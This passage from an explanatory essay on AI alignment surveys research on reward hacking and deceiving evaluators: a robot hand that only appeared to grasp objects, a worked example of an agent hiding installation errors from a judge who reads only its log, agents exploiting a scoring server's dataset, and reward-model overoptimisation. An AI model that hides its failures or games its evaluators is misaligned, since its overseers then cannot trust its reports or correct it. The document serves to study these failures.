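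All these limits depend on how likely the output was before optimisation. They don't help when an optimiser can produce things no human would write, as a search can when it builds an output piece by piece instead of selecting from human-like drafts. If people would never write an output, its human probability is zero, and multiplying that by a million still gives zero. An AI that writes it anyway exceeds every such limit, and its KL divergence from the human distribution is infinite. In Christiano's story about faked camera footage, for instance, we can't infer much about how often the search will find a bad plan from how often people have proposed one.

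### Staying close to a model of a human

Developers don't have the human distribution, so they measure KL divergence from a language model trained to predict what people write. Such a model gives some probability to almost any string of words.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter argue that imitators are probably safe by themselves, but they see a problem with using one to restrain a reward-maximiser. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a trusted policy (the people), a base policy (the model trained to predict them) and a proposed policy (the agent after reinforcement learning). Imitation training makes KL(trusted‖base) small and the reinforcement learning penalty keeps KL(proposed‖base) small, but KL(proposed‖trusted) can still be infinite.

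Suppose people never take a certain action, but the base policy gives it a probability of one in a thousand because the training data was too limited to rule it out. KL(trusted‖base) is then only 0.001. An agent that takes the action one time in a thousand matches the base policy exactly and incurs no penalty, even though no human would ever take it. Yudkowsky's dishonest imitator exploited the same gap.

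Cohen and colleagues show that the gap is hard to close even for an ideal learner. Their imitator considers every computable way of predicting people and gives more initial weight to shorter programs. Each predictor has a twin that behaves identically until some event happens for the first time, such as the agent's first email to the White House. After that event, the twin does whatever earns nearly the maximum reward. Because the event has never happened, the training data fit each predictor and its twin equally well.

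The twins need slightly longer programs, so the imitator gives them less weight, by a factor of 2 for each extra bit. Suppose that describing the event, the reward and the search for a good policy takes 100 extra bits, a figure invented for illustration. The twins then get at least about 2^(−100) of the total weight. But an agent that followed them completely would have a KL divergence from the imitator of at most 100 bits, or about 69 in the units used above. For an agent that writes a million words in its lifetime, that is about 0.00007 of those units per word.

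More training data helps, but very slowly. As the data grows, the simplest unprecedented events occur and are no longer unprecedented, so an agent has to wait for one that takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that is still unprecedented grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

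The theorem is about an ideal imitator, which real language models only roughly resemble. Cohen and colleagues therefore also tested Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. They found that it tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and that a reinforcement learning agent with a KL penalty tying it to Mixtral exploited this. They describe the result as "not catastrophic, but it is bad". The experiment supports the claim that imitators don't rule out simple behaviours people wouldn't choose. The theoretical argument also needs policies with nearly maximal reward to be simple in practice, which the experiment doesn't establish.

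The human-parity defence can't excuse failures of this kind, because the people the model learned from would not have behaved that way. Cohen and colleagues propose a different base policy, an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what a person would do. In theory this avoids the problem, but the ideal version would take too much computation to run, and they had no way to test an approximation.

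### Is it easier to fool a reviewer than to do good work?

These calculations assume that the judge will prefer some errors to the truth. In a forum discussion of a 2022 proposal by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, people disagreed centrally about how common such errors are. Leike wanted to build an AI good enough to help with alignment research, and people would then evaluate that research.

One critic objected that optimising for proposals that look promising to a reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer. The critic considered all possible ten-page documents that would look to a reviewer like good alignment proposals. Being good is an extra, complicated condition, so the critic expected the subset that really are good to be exponentially smaller.

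Another participant illustrated this with hypothetical numbers. Of the 2^10,000 possible strings of 10,000 bits, perhaps 2^200 are proposals that look promising to a reviewer and 2^100 are correct. A system that picked at random from the promising ones would almost never find a correct one. It would need another 100 bits of selection for correctness, which it could not get by selecting harder for proposals that look promising.

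A more optimistic participant replied that the same argument applies to human authors. If the argument were sound, nearly all alignment research that people write to look good would be persuasive and wrong, which he thought was "kind of true and kind of not true". He found it more useful to think about delegating the work to a sociopathic human. The critic answered that human authors can examine their own thinking, so they don't have to rely on the finished document alone. He added that an AI could more easily fake a line of reasoning that people would follow.

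The counting argument is weaker than it seems, because no real system picks at random from everything that looks good. In the invented example, 99.9% of the human drafts that look good are correct. Best-of-1,000 applies at most about 10 bits of selection (2^10 is 1,024), far too little to turn human-like drafts into random persuasive ones. But it still selects a persuasive error 63% of the time. The risk depends on how often the original drafts contain errors the judge prefers and how strongly the system selects for approval.

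The participants also disagreed about how much longer evaluations would help. The optimist agreed that people are easier to fool when the evaluation is short. But he thought that in a long evaluation, with well-informed critics looking for holes, doing good work would quickly become easier than faking it, though this would depend on the kind of work. Another participant guessed that 2^300 proposals might persuade a reviewer during training, 2^250 after a day of thought, 2^200 after a month and 2^150 after five years. If only 2^100 proposals were correct, the persuasive ones would still vastly outnumber them after five years.

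Longer evaluation helps in the worked example, but more selection can cancel the benefit. If extra time exposes nine in ten of the persuasive errors, only 0.01% of drafts still fool the judge. Best-of-1,000 then returns one of them 9.5% of the time, the same rate as best-of-100 with the hurried judge. Longer evaluation overcomes this effect if it exposes nearly all the persuasive errors, or if it leads the judge to prefer correct work to the errors that remain. A thousand careful verdicts are also expensive, which limits selection unless developers train a cheaper reward model to replace the judge.

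A participant also raised a version of the human-parity defence, arguing that if people can't evaluate alignment proposals, they will also have trouble persuading anyone to adopt good proposals written by humans. But reviewers may cope better with proposals from people who are trying to solve the problem than with proposals from a somewhat superhuman model trying to get the highest score. Another participant pointed out that human proposals may contain honest mistakes but are unlikely to come from a search for something that looks secure and isn't. This is a good answer to the defence because reviewers who accept human work rely partly on its author's good intentions.

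The participants used cryptography as a test case. One of them thought people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws. The optimist was sure that recognising a good encryption system is easier than inventing one, even though people often make mistakes. The sceptic then asked about AES, a widely used encryption standard that nobody has yet proved secure. He suggested that designing it might have taken only about a tenth of the effort spent learning to recognise a good system, for instance by discovering the attacks it had to resist.

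Leike thought people probably couldn't identify every good proposal and reject every bad one, though he wasn't certain they would fail at this for the first useful systems. He cared most about rejecting the bad ones, since a developer can make up for wrongly rejected good proposals by generating more. He was fairly optimistic about the weaker claim that people with AI assistance will be better at evaluating proposals than at writing them. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about research that experiments or formal methods can check than about conceptual research, which is harder to judge. He thinks AI could do much of the checkable research and use it to help automate the conceptual research.

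## Errors copied from human text and human labels

Selecting a model's outputs for approval can make a rare human error common. Many human errors are already common, though, and a model can pick these up without such selection, from the text it learns to continue or the labels it learns to predict.

### Common misconceptions

A language model may give a false answer because it has accurately learned training text that is wrong. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that the training text makes likely, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Other false answers come from learning the text badly, as when OpenAI's GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is 152,643. Larger models predict text better, so they should make fewer arithmetic mistakes but repeat more myths.

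To measure this, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. They tested a first batch on the largest version of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and dropped the questions it consistently got right. That left 437, and they used what they had learned to write 380 more without filtering them this way. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" passed. They also recorded whether each answer was informative.

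| Who answered | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Human participant | 94% | 87% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, "helpful" prompt | 58% | 21% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, standard prompt | 20% | 18% |
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters, standard prompt | 37% | 14% |

The "helpful" prompt instructed GPT-3 to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. With this prompt, GPT-3 had the highest truthfulness score of any model tested, but most of the gain came from declining to answer.

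Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, while the largest GPT-3 model answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Small models were more truthful partly because they often gave answers too vague to be false. Compared with the smallest GPT-3 model, the largest gave slightly more answers that were truthful and informative, and far more that were informative but false.

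Three checks count against the possibility that the questions exploited a quirk in how GPT-3 handles unusual wording, a concern because Lin and colleagues had chosen many of them after GPT-3 failed them. First, larger GPT-Neo and GPT-J models were also less truthful than smaller ones, though neither family was used to choose the questions. Second, when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to remove the misconception, larger models did better. For example, GPT-3 wrongly answered that fortune cookies originated in China, but correctly answered that chocolate chip cookies originated in the United States. Third, rephrasing the original questions made little difference, and GPT-3 still answered that goldfish have a three-second memory. If the wording had been the problem, the models should have had similar trouble with the edited questions and less with the rephrased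 ones. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to rule out weaknesses that depend on a question's meaning.

TruthfulQA doesn't show whether the models repeated myths at about the human rate. The human score comes from one participant, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested time of two minutes each, whereas GPT-3's training text came from a much more mixed group of people. Lin and colleagues also had each model choose the most likely word at every step, which can raise a common error well above the human rate without any further training. If 60% of writers repeat a myth, a faithful imitator that samples its answers at random will repeat it 60% of the time, but one that always gives its most likely answer will repeat it every time. This doesn't explain why larger models did worse, because they also did worse when Lin and colleagues sampled at random.

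### What happened to the benchmark and the effect

Progress looked slow at first. Lin and colleagues extrapolated linearly from the early multiple-choice scores of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences. At that rate, a model with 10^20 parameters would score only 48%, though they expected faster improvement in practice.

In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (January 2025) thought that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on a new version of the test. They reported that larger models no longer seemed to do worse, even among base models, which have learned only to continue text. Base models still scored well below chat models with similar general abilities, which suggests that the training developers add after imitation, including RLHF, removes many copied falsehoods.

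The 2021 trend therefore doesn't show that better imitation always produces more falsehoods. A more capable imitator may better distinguish a page that repeats a superstition from one that answers a question carefully. Its training data may also include TruthfulQA's questions and answers, which have been online for years.

*Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version of the test without seeing the questions. Several wrong options were often paraphrases of each other, so a test-taker could do well by picking the odd one out. In response, Evans and colleagues wrote a new version that pairs one correct answer with one incorrect answer. Nearly all the models they tested did better on the new version, which suggests that the models hadn't been relying on picking the odd one out.

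The new version also contains surface clues to the correct answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that uses only six surface features of an answer, such as its length and the number of negations. It picked the correct answer 68.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Negation was the most useful clue, partly because "no" is often the right reply to a question about a myth. Namjoo and colleagues released a subset of 476 question pairs with most of these clues removed. The classifier's accuracy shows that a model could exploit the clues, but not how much existing models do. A high score on the full test is therefore only moderate evidence that a model has stopped repeating misconceptions.

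### Learning from a weaker labeller

Labels can pass on errors just as text can, as when a reward model learns its raters' mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked how well human supervision would work once AI systems do things that people can't reliably evaluate. They studied an analogy in which a small model takes the place of the human supervisor.

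They trained a small language model, the supervisor, on correct labels and then had it label new examples, mistakes included. A much larger model, the student, learned from those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three scores:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (copy trained on correct labels − supervisor).

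If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would have a PGR of 0.

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every experiment. On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level supervisor, a much weaker model from 2019. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing with the smallest supervisors but more than 40% when the two models were closer in size. They did worst on the task most relevant to RLHF, predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, which is the job of a reward model. There they usually recovered only about 10%.

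Burns and colleagues also found clear signs of copying. In many cases, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they share some of the same mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors, even before it had gone through the training examples once. With unlimited examples, a student trained only to match the labels should learn to copy its supervisor perfectly.

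In experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger student models copied fewer of their small supervisors' errors than smaller students did, whereas in TruthfulQA larger models copied more human errors. A likely reason is that large models learn from huge amounts of human writing but get little training in imitating small models. The researchers call this problem "imitation saliency" and warn that it may make their results too optimistic. A future model will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so it may copy human mistakes much more easily.

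### Discouraging the student from copying

Burns and colleagues reduced copying with an auxiliary confidence loss, an extra training term that reinforces the student's own predictions even when they conflict with the labels. In a simplified version, the student's prediction is rounded to 0% or 100%, and training pulls the student towards a weighted average of that rounded value and the supervisor's label. Suppose the student gives a statement an 80% chance of being true and the supervisor gives it 30%. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 30%. If the rounded prediction and the label have equal weight, training pulls the student towards 65%, the average of 100% and 30%, so it still answers "true".

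On the language tasks, this raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student and smallest supervisor. It worked mostly by making the student agree less with the supervisor on examples the supervisor had got wrong. It helped less, or did harm, when the two models were close in size.

The confidence loss assumes that when the student disagrees with its supervisor, the student is more likely to be right. That is reasonable when GPT-4 learns from a model at GPT-2's level. But if a student had already learned from web text the myth that people use only ten per cent of their brains, and a well-informed person labelled it false, the confidence loss would make the myth harder to correct.

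Later work has tried to explain why students don't copy all of their supervisors' errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear*, a theoretical paper, describes earlier results in which the student improves because it can't fit the supervisor's mistakes, with larger gains when the two models fit each other less well. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) explains that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. A less accurate supervisor may therefore be better than a more accurate one if the student can't learn its errors. This is a problem for human supervision, because a model trained on so much human writing can probably represent most human errors.

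*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other explanations. The student may have greater capacity, its training may discourage complicated patterns more strongly, or developers may stop training before it has absorbed the errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training too long on weak labels. But it is hard to know when to stop without correct labels. Burns and colleagues improved the PGR on language tasks by 15 percentage points when they used correct labels to choose the stopping point, but they noted that this is cheating.

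Another approach is to remove bad labels before the student sees them. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a network to predict from the supervisor's internal activity whether each label is correct, and the student then learns only from the labels the network predicts are correct. The method doesn't directly carry over to human supervisors, because developers can't read their internal activity in this way.

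The highest recent score comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods on a pair of small open models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 0.97. On mathematics and coding tasks, which the agents had not used to develop their best method, it scored 0.94 and 0.47 respectively. Anthropic also tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement.

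The agents could submit each idea to a server that used correct labels to calculate its PGR. Some of the 0.97 may therefore come from choosing methods that happened to suit that dataset, and Anthropic says the agents tend to exploit a dataset's peculiarities. People supervising a system whose work they couldn't evaluate would not have the correct labels needed to score ideas this way.

### Where cognitive biases come from

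Cognitive biases are systematic errors in judgement, which makes them harder to spot than a false statement. For example, people may prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are the same. Language models show many of the same biases. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) investigated whether models acquire these biases in pretraining, when they learn to continue text, or in instruction tuning, when they learn from example instructions and responses. Earlier work had found stronger biases after instruction tuning, which made the examples a likely cause.

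Itzhak and colleagues used a method they call cross-tuning. They fine-tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on Tulu-2 and Flan, the instruction datasets that went with them. They repeated every combination with three random seeds to measure the effect of chance. If the biases came from the instruction data, models that shared a dataset should show similar biases, but if they came from pretraining, each model should keep its own pattern whichever dataset it learned from.

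The test for each of 32 biases compares the model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version designed to trigger the bias. In the anchoring test, the neutral version asks what percentage to allocate to some purpose, and the other version first asks whether the percentage should be more than 74%. The score is positive if the model's answers shift in the direction the human bias predicts, and negative if they shift the other way.

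The models grouped more closely by pretraining than by instruction data. On a measure of how well models fit their groups, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. A score of 0.104 still means that the groups overlapped a lot. Itzhak and colleagues also found closer grouping by pretraining in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fine-tuned.

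A model may get a bias from pretraining without having copied it from people. OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and training data, and either could explain why their results differ. The results for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, also don't look like simple copying. In one test, T5 scored 0.50 after its original fine-tuning, which matches the human bias, but OLMo scored −0.32, the opposite bias. Both had scored close to zero before fine-tuning.

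Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out. This fits their finding that most cross-tuned models kept the direction of the original model's bias. But they didn't measure people on the same questions, so their results can't show whether the models exhibit any of the biases as often as people do.

### The three questions for copied errors

| Case | Would a faithful imitator make the error as often? | Does it become more common under optimisation pressure? | Do the judges miss it? |
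|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | Yes, if it learned from people who hold them | Not in general, since chat models do better than base models | Only if they share the misconception or don't check |
| A supervisor's labelling errors | Yes, if it copies the labels exactly | Burns and colleagues didn't test this | The supervisor does, but someone with correct labels doesn't |
| Cognitive biases | Perhaps, though some model biases run against the human ones | Itzhak and colleagues didn't test this | Probably, if they have the same bias |

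Of the failures in this section, misconceptions are the most clearly inherited. Labelling errors are inherited when the student model simply copies them. The evidence suggests that cognitive biases come from pretraining, but it doesn't establish that people are the source.

Training a student model longer on the same labels is different from training it harder to win approval, because the student is still only learning to match its supervisor. Burns and colleagues trained reward models on weak labels but never trained another model to score highly on those reward models, so their results show how much error a reward model can inherit, but not how much such training would amplify it.

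### Why human parity is a better excuse here

The human-parity defence is strongest for copied errors because the AI adds no new way of going wrong. If a model repeats a medical myth as often as the people it learned from, a user is no more likely to hear the myth from the model than from one of them. The human error rate also remains a useful guide to the model's error rate, though not after heavy selection. The usual remedies for human error still work, such as consulting a reliable source or asking a better-informed person to label the data.

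The defence that a human would have failed too still depends on how careful that human is. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3 may have been no worse than many of the people whose writing it learned from, but it was far worse than a person with a web browser and two minutes per question.

Majority voting can correct more errors among people than among copies of a model with the same error rate. If eleven people each get 30% of yes/no questions wrong and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong about 8% of the time. If a model also gets 30% wrong and always gives its most likely answer, eleven copies of it make the same mistakes, so their majority vote is still wrong 30% of the time. Sampling the answers at random makes the copies disagree more often, but voting then mostly recovers the model's most likely answer, which may be a myth.

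Human errors cancel only partly, because people learn from each other. If each of eleven people has a 60% chance of believing a myth, the majority will endorse it about 75% of the time, even if their errors are otherwise independent. But people differ in what they have read and whom they trust, and one well-informed dissenter may persuade the rest. Identical copies of a model include no such dissenter, but a developer who finds an error can correct it in all of them at once.

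Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Lin and colleagues compared the largest model from each of four families and found that on 25% of the questions, all four gave a false, informative answer. Given the models' individual error rates, this would have happened on only about 18% of the questions if their errors were independent. Models that learn from similar text are likely to share some of its errors, so AI systems that write research and check each other's work may miss the same mistakes.

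## Fooling the judge and fooling the learned copy of the judge

Training an AI to score highly on a reward model can teach it to exploit mistakes that the reward model shares with its raters (a gap between R* and R-human) or mistakes that only the reward model makes (a gap between R-human and R-train). Early RLHF experiments at OpenAI produced clear examples of both.

### A robot hand that only seemed to grasp

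In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used RLHF to train agents on simulated robotics tasks and Atari games without showing them the score. Now and then a person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each 1–2 seconds long, and picked the better one. Contractors took 3–5 seconds per pair on average. About 900 comparisons, less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

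OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects. Instead, it moved between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The judges saw a flat video and couldn't tell how far the hand was from the object, so they approved. The reward model had correctly predicted that they would approve of this behaviour.

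The researchers responded by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Collecting more comparisons from the original view would not have helped, because each one could have repeated the same mistake. Although anyone watching those clips might have been fooled, this is a created failure, because a person steering the hand would have tried to pick the object up. The example illustrates the problem, but the post doesn't report how often the trick occurred or how many judges it fooled.

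In another experiment from the same project, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, using labels calculated from the real game score. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same shots. Anyone watching could see that neither side was scoring, but the reward model had learned only part of what the score rewards. Its labels were correct but covered only early play. The researchers concluded that people should keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

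### When judges see only part of what happened

The robot hand succeeded because people rated what the camera showed. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general case, in which judges see only part of what an agent does. In its model, the judge forms a belief about what happened and tends to choose whichever behaviour has the higher expected value under that belief. Given unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF learns how good each course of events looks to the judge and trains the agent to look as good as possible.

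Let G be the true value of a course of events, and G-obs the value the judge expects after seeing the visible part. The judge can err in two directions:

overestimation error E⁺ = max(0, G-obs − G)

underestimation error E⁻ = max(0, G − G-obs).

Lang and colleagues compare the trained agent with the agent that performs best by the true standard. The trained agent shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is higher than the best agent's and it also looks better to the judge. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower but its true performance is worse.

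Their example of deceptive inflation is an agent that installs software while the judge reads only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 10, a visible error −4, a hidden error −6 and doing nothing 0. Installation works half the time. Honest logging is then worth 3 on average, and hiding errors is worth 2. But after a hidden error the log is empty, and the judge can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If the judge thinks an empty log has a 10% chance of meaning a hidden error, an empty log looks worth −0.6, so hiding errors looks worth 4.7 on average. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. Honest logging looks better only if the judge thinks an empty log means a hidden error more than two-thirds of the time.

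Overjustification happens when the judge is too suspicious. Suppose another installer reports only errors, so a successful installation produces no output and the judge suspects that the agent skipped it. The agent can switch on detailed logging, which proves that the installation worked but fills the log with text the judge would rather not read. If the judge is suspicious enough, RLHF teaches the agent to do this every time. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a one-hour meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

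Telling judges to be more suspicious can therefore replace one failure with the other. In a simulated version of the first task, the judge thought a silent log meant a hidden error 90% of the time. The agent didn't hide errors, but it did show overjustification.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must occur if what the judge sees is fully determined by what happened and the agent that looks best is not the agent that is best. The amount by which an agent looks better than it is equals its average E⁺ minus its average E⁻. The trained agent looks better than the best agent but is worse, so this difference must be larger for the trained agent. Its average E⁺ must therefore be higher than the best agent's, or its average E⁻ must be lower.

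If developers know what the judge believes after seeing each log, they can correct for it. In four small simulations where standard RLHF failed, a corrected version found the best behaviour in three, although Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the judge's choices didn't contain enough information. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors, so developers can't infer from the choices how the judge values each case. All these judges were simulated, but Wen and colleagues tried to show that RLHF teaches models to fool real people.

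In the first installation example, the judge's 10% estimate might be accurate for human administrators, who seldom hide errors. Training makes the estimate wrong, because the agent learns to hide errors precisely when the judge doesn't expect it to. According to Lang and colleagues, a perfectly rational judge who knew exactly how the agent behaved would avoid this problem, but they consider such a judge unrealistic.

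### Summaries that people rejected

In the second early case, people could see the failure. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. With ordinary amounts of optimisation, this worked well. People preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to summaries by the posts' own authors 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the authors' summaries, the figure was 43%.

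The researchers then trained a series of models against an earlier version of the reward model, with different KL penalties, and asked people to compare the models' summaries with the original ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people's ratings fell increasingly short of the reward model's predictions. Eventually the two were anti-correlated, so a higher score from the reward model tended to mean a worse summary.

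Tests on ordinary summaries showed little sign of this. When people made small edits to improve summaries, a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the edits made a summary shorter, the model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. The over-optimisation test used an earlier reward model, whose accuracy may have been different.

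Stiennon and colleagues also describe an earlier summarisation project in which labellers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. A more accurate reward model would only have learned the labellers' wrong standard more exactly. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave their own labellers detailed instructions, regular feedback and a chat room for questions. These labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

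### How far a reward model can be pushed

Measuring this rise and fall precisely would take a huge number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model. Since the gold score is correct by definition in this setup, any failure must come from the proxy.

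The gold score followed simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and R the gain in gold score:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The researchers fitted α and β to each set of results. In the best-of-N formula, α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β is how quickly that gain shrinks as the distance grows. The reinforcement learning formula doesn't hold at very small distances, but α and β play similar roles at larger ones.

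The best place to stop optimizing is where the slope of the gold score is zero. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25, values invented for illustration. Best-of-N then peaks at about 148 drafts, with a gain of 1. The gain is still 0.95 at 1,000 drafts and 0.66 at 60,000, and it reaches zero at about 24 million. A developer who went somewhat past the peak would lose little, but the proxy's score would keep rising, so the developer couldn't tell from it that anything had gone wrong. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-N formula using data up to 1,000 drafts and then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000.

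The two coefficients reflect different kinds of error. Suppose that the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. The real share of any rise in the proxy score is then

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. Noise of this kind slows progress but can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues use it to explain why α is smaller than the proxy's rate of increase. They attribute most of the fall, and most of β, to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length long after it stops helping.

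Larger proxies had a smaller β, so developers could optimise against them for longer before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

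They also use the formula to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons during reinforcement learning. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the total gain is

k · (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The extra βd log k comes from correcting the reward model before the answers move too far from its training data. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together, which the researchers didn't test.

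Over-optimisation also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on preference data in one step, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Penalising length changed the results but didn't prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

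A more recent law, from *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), includes the amount of preference data as well as the amount of optimisation. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results, which came from a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The law makes the relationship easier to predict, but the judge is again a model. Gao and colleagues point out that human labels can also differ from what people want, citing the robot hand as an example. Experiments with a gold model can't measure that gap.

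### When a small KL divergence offers no protection

Developers penalise a model's KL divergence from the original model in the hope that the reward model's errors will be small near the original. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this can fail if very large errors are not rare enough. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

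Suppose that in the original model's outputs the error exceeds t with probability t⁻³. An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion outputs. If an agent produces such outputs 1% of the time, it gains at least 10 points of reward on average, at the KL divergence of about 0.15 nats worked out earlier. It can gain the same 10 points by making errors above a million in one output in 100,000, at a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. By making rarer and more extreme errors, the agent can make the KL penalty arbitrarily small. The rest of its outputs can stay the same, so average quality needn't improve.

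This strategy doesn't work when the error has a light tail. If the chance of an error above t is e⁻ᵗ, the strategy requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats whether t is a thousand or a million. Kwa and colleagues prove in general that if the reward is light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain.

Kwa and colleagues' theorem shows that such agents exist, but not that training would find one. They think an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to let both the reward and the KL divergence grow. They worry more about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. Once the reward is large, such an agent can gain more by making its rare errors more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

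They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for text written by a chat model were roughly normally distributed, and so light-tailed. One test with random strings was ambiguous. A direct search found some high-scoring strings, but they were so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it can't rule out worse ones.

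This evidence makes the extreme case less worrying for those reward models, but it doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty should let quality rise indefinitely if quality has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of quality. They think the errors are probably not independent, and that the outputs with the most inflated scores also tend to be bad. If so, a KL penalty may not be enough even without heavy tails.

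### Where reward models differ from people

All these results give the reward model's error as a single quantity. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, broke it down by five surface features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. They had a language model rewrite answers to produce pairs that differed mainly in one feature. Three people voted on each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the scores of four reward models.

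For both jargon and vagueness, the reward models conflicted with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. They favoured the answer with more jargon, or the vaguer answer, far more often than people did. Averaged over the five features, the conflict rate was 39.4%.

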